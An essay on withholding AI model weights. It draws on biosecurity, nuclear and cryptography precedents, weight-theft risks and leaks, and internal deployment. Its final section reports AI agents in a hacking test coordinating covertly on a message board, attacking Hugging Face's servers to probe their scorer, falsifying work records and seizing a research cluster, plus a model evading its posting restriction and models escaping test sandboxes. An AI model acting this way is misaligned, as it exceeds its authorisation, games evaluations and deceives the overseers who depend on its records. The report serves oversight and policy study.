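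In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, reviewed both.

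The board thought the main result was valuable because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but it feared that the details would let others make such a virus. It therefore recommended publishing the papers without those details. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that only selected scientists would have received the full versions. But no system existed for sharing the details selectively. Months later, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board was still calling for one and warning that it raised many legal questions.

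In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind so that governments could discuss them. The pause lasted about a year and stopped new work, whereas the board's advice concerned work the teams had already finished.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. Its standard was to favour unrestricted communication unless people could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to the public, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

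Most members decided that the papers did not meet that test, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that American redactions might damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters found Fouchier's manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations. Meta's assessors make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model "uniquely enables" a threat scenario, and the board's split suggests that independent experts could disagree about that too.

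The board could only advise. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made Fouchier obtain an export licence for the manuscript.

The board wrote that officials should identify and manage such risks early in a project rather than after scientists have done the research, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the government had launched a policy of that kind the day before the board announced its reversal. Under it, agencies would routinely review the risks of federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

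Reviewing the work also proved difficult. In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with review by a health department panel. Critics complained that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them (Reason, 2025). The government introduced a new policy in 2024 but quickly rescinded it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

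The U.S. government's current rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibit federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. When research might have such an outcome, the scientist and a committee at the institution must assess it, and a single independent body then advises the funding agency. A scientist whose project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must halt it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a project can lose existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

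Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy and said it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's definitions were too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Under the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged stay paused until it has its own rules, which were due by mid-November.

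The US government has almost reversed its approach of 2011, when the NIH-funded experiments were already complete and the dispute was over whether to publish the results. The government now refuses to fund such experiments but restricts publication only lightly. Journal editors "could consider" stricter review, and an agency may make some control of information a condition of funding. A company or charity can still fund the work, though an institution that receives federal money for life sciences must report it.

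The policy also treats designing a pathogen differently from making one. Scientists may use computer models to design new forms of biological agents unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. The strict rules apply once somebody proposes to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. This makes sense if the concern is laboratory accidents, but it leaves the design, which somebody else might use, almost unregulated. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

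### Fission: secrecy by agreement, then by law

Physicists had faced the same choice in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. He and a few friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships stop publishing their results. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

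Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered "Nuts!" to the proposal that physicists withhold their results from publication. In March 1939, after Germany had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's paper. Prominent British physicists promised to support the plan.

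Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, refused to join the pact. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the team apparently refused because of a letter published in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart gives other reasons, drawing on the team's recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. The team also doubted that private manuscripts could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union. It did not believe that everyone would keep to the pact, and if others published first, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.

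The agreement collapsed after one refusal, and physicists kept publishing freely for about another year. Fermi had argued as soon as the French paper appeared that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission, was still unpublished. Developers who disagree about marginal risk are similarly arguing over whether a rival's release has already made the dangerous capabilities available.

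Even Szilard, who had most wanted secrecy, did not consistently favour it. In February 1940, having heard nothing further from the government about his work, he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to set up a chain reaction in graphite and uranium. He later called this "drastic action" in a recollection held by the UC San Diego Library. In his covering letter (Szilard, 1940), he told the editor that somebody ought to make inquiries in Washington about the paper. He was apparently using the prospect of publication to make officials pay attention.

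That April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals, and physicists' censorship of their own work soon became fairly complete. It came too late to hide that neutrons could split uranium and release more neutrons. But Weart's list of unpublished discoveries includes three from the spring of 1940 that were much closer to a weapon: that carbon would work in a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be isolated for a bomb. Secrecy can therefore be useful even after the general idea is public, if the later steps are hard to work out.

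In the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, Congress replaced this agreement among scientists with a legal rule. Under the law, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are Restricted Data unless the government has declassified them. No official has to classify the information first, so people often call it "born secret". The government interprets the rule as covering a private citizen who works out a weapon's design without seeing a secret file.

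The government tested that reading in March 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editors said he had used only public information. The government answered that public facts could become secret when someone combined them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

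Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. The magazine's supporters argued that other countries would have the bomb eventually, and Warren replied that time itself can be very important. His main reason for stopping the article was a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped it, the mistake could be corrected later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. This is close to the option-value argument for withholding weights.

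The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. During that time an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. EBSCO says officials reclassified them and closed the library. Officials also classified a letter in which physicists listed public sources for the supposed secret, and seven newspapers printed the letter. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule can bind a journalist.

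Nuclear secrecy has been more successful than that episode suggests. Warren pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But a country also needs uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and guarded by governments, so it is difficult to tell how much of the delay came from keeping documents secret.

### Directive 189: classify it or leave it open

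In September 1985 President Reagan set the opposite default for most other science. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, covers federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and holds that these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the funding agency should use classification and decide whether to classify before it awards the money, according to the statement in the Reagan Library (1985).

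The directive rules out a middle category of research that is unclassified but that the funder does not want published. Universities have relied heavily on the directive. COGR (2001), a document from an association of research universities, treated it as excluding their fundamental research from export controls. But critics doubted from the start that the directive was so firm, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum.

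The bird flu papers showed the problem with having no category between classified and open research. The government could either try to classify the American work, which would have kept it from the foreign health officials who most needed it, or ask the authors and journals to leave out some information, which it did. The 2026 biology policy follows the directive's logic more closely, since the main decision comes before funding is awarded.

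The directive does not cover commercial AI models, because its definition of fundamental research excludes industrial development, whose results companies normally keep to themselves. Companies don't have to justify withholding such a model, and they haven't promised outsiders that they will see it.

### Cryptography: a restriction that gave way

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little competition from universities until the 1970s, when academics began publishing strong new methods of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that conference papers on the subject might break the arms export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, asked for a compromise, and in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors send papers to the NSA before publication but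 be free to refuse any changes it requested. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his patent applications in 1978.

This arrangement was much weaker than Szilard's because it left every decision to the author. It also depended on the NSA explaining what was wrong with a paper, which the agency often could not do without revealing what it knew. Some researchers cooperated, but the scheme could not hold back a field that was growing in many countries.

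Export control gave the government more power, since the rules treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook with encryption programs printed in it could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk containing the same programs needed a licence. The decision treated the book as a description and the disk as a tool, but anyone abroad could type or scan the printed code and have the tool within hours. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program whose author was under criminal investigation after it spread abroad, demonstrated this by having its code published as a book. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996.

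Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed the rules so that people could post encryption source code online after little more than notifying officials. Business pressure mattered at least as much as the courts. American companies were losing sales to foreign ones that could offer strong encryption, which customers needed for shopping and banking online.

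### Where the comparison with weights works

| Precedent | Who decided | Was the work dangerous before publication? | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | An advisory board, the journals and, for one paper, the Dutch government | Yes, the virus could escape | No |
| Gain-of-function rules, 2026 | The funder, on independent advice | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Authors and editors | Hardly, at that stage | Not in 1939, largely from 1940 |
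| Nuclear weapons data, from 1946 | The state | Yes, through accidents and theft | Mostly, but not against *The Progressive* |
| Cryptography, 1981–2000 | Authors, then export officials | No | No |

In all these cases, people could do the work without publishing it. Restricting publication made the public safer only when the danger came from readers. Withholding Fouchier's paper would not have protected people in Rotterdam if the virus had escaped from his laboratory. Larch, the imaginary hacking model, is like the fission papers if its only danger is misuse by outsiders. A model that breaks out of a test environment is more like the virus. US biology policy now limits research like Fouchier's more strictly than its publication, and an AI framework would likewise need to limit developing that kind of model more strictly than releasing it.

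A weight file differs from all the papers because it is the working tool, and people who download it need only computers to run it. Fouchier's readers would have needed a laboratory, the right materials and considerable skill, and Morland's would have needed an industry. Publishing weights is closer to mailing out samples of a virus than to describing how to make one. One argument that helped the cryptographers, that programmers read and write source code as a language, is also weaker for weights. Nobody reads the 816 billion numbers in Muse Spark Open that way, although researchers do learn from studying them.

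The same difference makes the restriction easier to maintain. Encryption controls failed partly because a printed program and a working one were almost interchangeable. A paper on how a company trained a model does not give readers the model, so a developer can publish its methods and keep most of the protection by withholding the weights. That protection is lost if a rival publishes equivalent weights. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 left Meta in roughly the position Fermi was in after Joliot published his paper.

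Redaction also works differently for models. An editor can cut the dangerous paragraph from a finished paper, but the closest equivalent for a model is filtering its training data, which has to happen during development. AI developers do have the advantage of closed release, which millions of people use and which lets them benefit from the work, though imperfectly, without being given the dangerous part. The biosecurity board wanted a way to do this and could not get one.

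The largest difference may be in who gains from withholding. Joliot feared that silence would lose him credit and research money, and a virologist with an unpublished paper has little to show for the work. Scientists who withheld results made a sacrifice, which was some evidence that they believed in the danger. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model or use it to build the next one, and may earn more than if it had published them. Its decision to withhold is easier to keep to than the physicists' pact was, but is much weaker evidence of the risk, and the company has no reason to hurry to find out whether the model is safe.

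The nuclear states are the closest precedent for an AI company that keeps a model in-house, because they kept their designs secret while building the weapons for themselves. But Congress wrote the rules for American nuclear secrets, and a judge heard the case when somebody challenged them. An AI company funds and builds the model and also decides whether to release it. Members of the review body under the 2026 biology policy must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but at Meta, one of the two executives who approved the release of Muse Spark also ran the laboratory that built it.

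## How are withheld weights protected at companies built around open release?

A company that withholds a dangerous model has to protect the weights mostly by its own efforts, whereas governments that kept nuclear designs secret had soldiers and criminal law. If someone steals the weights and posts them, the model is openly released without the company's consent. The gap between the release and development thresholds is therefore only as useful as the company's security. In the invented example of Larch, a 7.5% chance of theft was enough to make internal use a bad choice. Security is particularly difficult for open-weight developers because they have spent years learning to distribute weights.

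### How weights get out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report. It focused on weights because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

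Some thieves break in from outside, by exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords. It began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the program's maker had fixed the flaw. Attackers can also go through suppliers, as in December 2022, when somebody tampered with software that the PyTorch library depended on.

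Insiders already have access to the weights and may leak them for money, under threat or out of conviction. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Partners such as customers, contractors and outside researchers may lose a copy they legitimately hold or pass it on. Weights can also leak through carelessness. Microsoft's AI researchers once accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, and a company that guards its main store of weights well can still lose them through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

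The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which helps defenders because a company can watch for large transfers or slow them down. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes take about 23 days to transfer. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to ordinary work.

People can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights. A rival can train its own model on answers from a public API. This is a form of distillation, the technique Meta used to make Muse Glimmer. The copy learns only what the answers contain, so good refusals keep out some dangerous knowledge, but general skill in programming or science still transfers. An internal-only model is safer from distillation because outsiders can't query it. RAND suggests limiting how many queries one account can make, though its experts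 were very unsure how well thieves or defenders would do in this area.

### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, tracking of copies |
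| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

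RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A company that has carefully reached SL2 may therefore withstand most hackers but remain exposed to its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Each level includes the measures of those below it and costs much more than the one before. Some SL5 measures could take years to put in place.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. Securing sites that only run finished models may be more achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes such sites, with one-way data links and very simple components, and concludes that companies could build them with proven technology. Because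 the software would be fixed and outside connections limited, these sites would be much less useful for further developing a withheld model than for using it.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced the first LLaMA large language model in late February 2023. It let people apply for access to the model instead of releasing it as a public chatbot. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta normally approved only researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

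On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its LLaMA model, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users of the board soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Vice described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported. Some advocates of open research hoped the leak would push developers to put safeguards in place.

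The LLaMA leak is poor evidence of how Meta would guard a model it had rated high risk, because Meta had not judged LLaMA too dangerous to publish and released its first safety framework nearly two years later. The leak is much better evidence about screening applicants and giving each of them the file. Screening can make the average recipient trustworthy, but the file can still leak through one recipient who is careless or unwilling to protect it.

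Suppose each holder of the weights has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with 12 holders and 63% with 200. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer cannot make up for a long list of recipients by choosing them a little more carefully.

Meta's current framework still allows "limited deployment", in which it gives a finished model to a few vetted outsiders, but it does not specify whether they would receive the weights or use the model on Meta's servers. The 2023 leak of LLaMA's weights, which Meta had shared with approved researchers, suggests that this matters more than the vetting.

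### Mistral's early model, January 2024

A model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan in January 2024. Early users found that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French developer Mistral had published, on most of their tests, and that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Users suspected that the model was Mistral's, but some guessed that the company had posted it on purpose, since it was known for releasing models with little or no announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a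 few selected customers.

Mistral chose the customer, but one of the customer's employees leaked the model. A developer that gives a partner the weights also depends on the partner's hiring, training and computer security. RAND's third security level therefore calls for suppliers to be as secure as the developer. Few early customers of a young company would meet that standard.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer work out whose copy got out and may discourage leaks by people who know about it, but cannot bring the copy back. Someone had also quantised the copy, shortening the numbers in it to make the file smaller, and it still performed very well. Defenders who rely on the size of the weights to prevent theft should therefore allow for a thief who shrinks the file before moving it.

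Mistral's reputation for open release also made the leak harder to recognise. Outsiders and perhaps some staff may assume that an open-weight developer released the weights on purpose, whereas they would recognise a leak from a company that never publishes weights. People will keep downloading the file while the company decides what to say.

### What Meta has promised

Meta's first framework limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. It promised protection against hacking and theft at both levels, but for critical-risk models it added the qualification "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which made the wording weaker for the more dangerous models.

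The first half of the qualification is reasonable, because a company shouldn't claim that it will stop a determined attack by a leading state if nobody can yet do so. The second half is harder to defend, because it lets Meta weigh its own costs against a harm that would fall mostly on other people. A company that found adequate security too expensive could stop developing the model instead.

Version 2, from April 2026, keeps the qualification but drops both limits on who may have access. At the high and critical levels, Meta now promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" for the weights, but it does not define "heightened" or list the baseline controls. Meta could keep this promise while giving almost any number of people access. The old limits contained no numbers either, but an outsider could have said with confidence that opening a critical model to a thousand engineers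 would break them.

The change would be reasonable if Meta had replaced limits on who can access the weights with limits on what those people can do with them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggested reducing the conflict with software that lets many people use a model but very few copy it, and noted that most work with weights does not require unrestricted reading of the whole file. Meta does not commit to using such software.

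Two other gaps affect models that Meta keeps in-house. First, Meta words the baseline controls as applying to models it releases under the framework, although it adds that strong security is important while it develops any model that could enable a catastrophe. Second, Meta states no consequence for weak security at the high risk level. Poor security could in principle stop work on a critical-risk model, because Meta counts theft as a danger of development. But a high-risk model like Larch needs only the heightened controls, and Meta does not commit to pausing work if they prove inadequate.

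### What Meta has disclosed about Muse Spark

Meta also promised to describe its security in the report that accompanies each release. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the description takes up less than a page and has five parts:

- a central inventory of weights and their locations, with a process for finding copies that nobody has registered
- a sensitivity score for each saved version of a model, with stricter controls at higher scores
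- limits on who can read or change the weights
- a central team that watches for theft or tampering and responds to it
- research into likely attackers

These measures are sensible because the inventory deals with forgotten copies, and scoring every saved version lets protection begin before a finished model has failed a test. Early protection matters because the framework's heightened controls depend on the risk tier, which Meta assigns only after evaluating the model. RAND suggested that companies could protect potentially dangerous models by default until they had assessed them.

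But none of these descriptions lets a reader judge whether the measures work. Meta does not give a security level, the number of people who can reach the weights, or the kind of attacker it expects to stop. It mentions no outside audit or simulated attack in that section, though it hired outsiders to test how the model behaves. It also does not say whether Spark's high rating in chemistry and biology triggered the heightened controls that the framework requires. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details could help an attacker, but a company can publish an auditor's conclusion without them.

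Protecting the weights matters more than the short section suggests, because Spark's final rating depends on it. Meta assumed users would have no access to the weights, so it did not test what malicious users could do by retraining the model. The rating of moderate or lower after safeguards therefore applies only while the weights stay with Meta. Without the account monitoring and filters, a stolen Spark would have returned to a high rating. The thief might also have added capabilities through further training.

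### Guarding weights at a company that shares them

RAND points out that there is no benefit to securing particular copies of a model once it is public. A developer that expects to publish a model therefore has little reason to spend heavily on protecting it. But the developer can't know whether it should publish until it has built and tested the model, so it has to protect the weights from the first training run as if it might withhold them. If the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 had leaked in the weeks after Meta promised to publish them, Meta could no longer have withheld them, even if later tests had given it reason to.

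Researchers would also have to change how they work. Those used to published models expect to download the weights, make variants and send them to colleagues. At SL3, they would use a leading model through restricted software, and no one could approve sensitive access alone. Companies that publish models also have accounts and tools for uploading weights to public sites, so one mistaken command could leak a withheld model. Keeping withheld models on systems that those tools cannot reach would cost little compared with most of RAND's measures.

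Staff are a more delicate problem. People who join an open-weight developer often believe in openness, and some may see a decision to withhold a model as a betrayal of the company's purpose. RAND describes how a spy can exploit this by posing as someone who shares the employee's ideals, such as a belief that the company should be more transparent, without admitting to working for a foreign government. Explaining why a model is being withheld would probably help, since a company that has long praised openness cannot expect staff to accept an exception on trust. Explanations would not replace the access monitoring that SL3 calls for.

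Employees can also give away what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques that make models better, which are held in code, documents and people's heads and can pass to a rival in a short conversation. Companies that publish their research deliberately release many of these techniques, which shortens the time before somebody else can build an equivalent model. RAND adds that most leading developers may already follow the basic precautions for protecting such knowledge. That is less certain at companies that normally publish their work when a project ends.

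Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether any of this has happened. RAND studied rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that effective security needs capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. Meta has named the executives responsible, but its requirements are vague, and the checks and enforcement it describes are internal. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research examined the control of AI agents at OpenAI and found weaknesses the company had missed, which is a good reason to want outside review at Meta. A review of weight security would need people who know how to steal weights.

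The 2024 leak is also a poor guide to Mistral's current security. Nobody posted GLM-5.3's weights during the two weeks Z.AI kept them private before release, but someone could still have stolen them, since a spy would usually have good reason to keep quiet. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

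## Who governs what an internal-only model may do?

Strong security can keep a withheld model's weights inside the company, but it doesn't limit how the company uses the model. Staff can give it access to code and servers, rely on it for research and train other models on its answers. In July 2026, agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

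### What a company can do with a model it keeps

Suppose Larch, the imaginary hacking model, is too dangerous to release but is allowed to stay in development. The company's programmers can use it to write and review code, which usually means letting it read the company's files and run commands. Researchers can use it to design and run experiments and grade the results. The company can train a smaller model on Larch's answers, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and release the smaller model if it passes its own assessment. It can also run Larch behind a product, for instance to detect fraud. Larch could then affect millions of people who never send it a request.

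Meta's definitions don't settle whether running a model behind a product counts as internal use. A model is in internal deployment if only Meta's staff can use it, and in closed release if Meta releases it widely in its products. For example, a fraud detector that only engineers can query, but that checks every customer's payment, partly fits both definitions.

Companies tend to configure internal models differently from public ones, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). These differences make mistakes more serious. An internal agent that misunderstands an instruction may change the software that trains the next model, rather than give one customer a bad answer as a public chatbot would.

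Staff can misuse the model too. Testers need versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, such as the variant of Muse Spark 1.1 that Meta left without refusal training, so some employees can use a more dangerous model than any customer will get. These employees are far fewer than customers, and the company knows who they are, but it still has to log their requests and have someone independent check the logs.

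A model that speeds up research also leaves less time to test its successor. If Larch cuts the time between generations from a year to four months, safety staff have a third of the time to test each model, and will get less done unless Larch speeds up their work equally. Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI says it plans to filter synthetic data (training material generated by models) more strictly, because such data could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

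The company may also gain an advantage that outsiders can't see. If Larch can find flaws in almost any program, its developer may know more about the weaknesses in competitors' products than the competitors do. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the ones that AI researchers elsewhere understand least. Competitors and governments can't respond to a model they have never heard of, as they could to a product that worried them.

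### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, OpenAI was testing the prototype and Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, it ran them without several protections that customer versions have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each assigned one task and intended to work alone and offline.

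Two months earlier, in May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some had used the service to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both late that month. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident had not realised how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

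On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it over the next few days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

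The agents were trying to pass their tests. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents had found a shortcut to the right answers, but they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

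Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others declined to take part. One agent stopped because it recognised the action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A rule that agents must ask permission offers little protection if they accept permission from each other.

Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than just the scorer. But even small falsifications matter, because developers depend on such records to supervise their models.

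Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew about it. By the time an alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, agents had also attacked its own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It then quarantined the prototype's weights.

OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from running the monitors on an attack OpenAI had already studied, so the monitors might do worse against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also found that models attacked systems outside their task over 100 times less often when they had the software and instructions it gives ChatGPT users. Testers have a good reason to remove refusals when they measure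 hacking ability, but they could have monitored the agents without affecting the scores.

OpenAI's thresholds did little to prevent this. The release threshold was irrelevant because the company had no plan to release the prototype. If a model that can hack is below the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards against its misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. Running tens of thousands of agents was large-scale, but OpenAI apparently treated it as testing, not deployment.

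### Other models that went beyond their instructions

On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its agents, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier paused the internal deployment of a different model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. In one evaluation, they told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The public benchmark had instructions to post results to GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results there.

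OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries on the benchmark cited the model's method, and so did one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing it. An internal-only model had therefore contributed to public research and helped a competitor's model through a post OpenAI never approved.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of its actions, because each step can look acceptable when the result is not. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the following weeks. This deployment went much better than the hacking test because it started small and was monitored, so staff could see what the model was doing. The new safeguards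 did not cover the hacking test, which OpenAI ran during the same period.

Claude models also escaped supposedly sealed-off hacking tests at Anthropic and entered outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models included an internal one and that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Searches found no detailed account of test incidents at Meta or Google, though either company may have had one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

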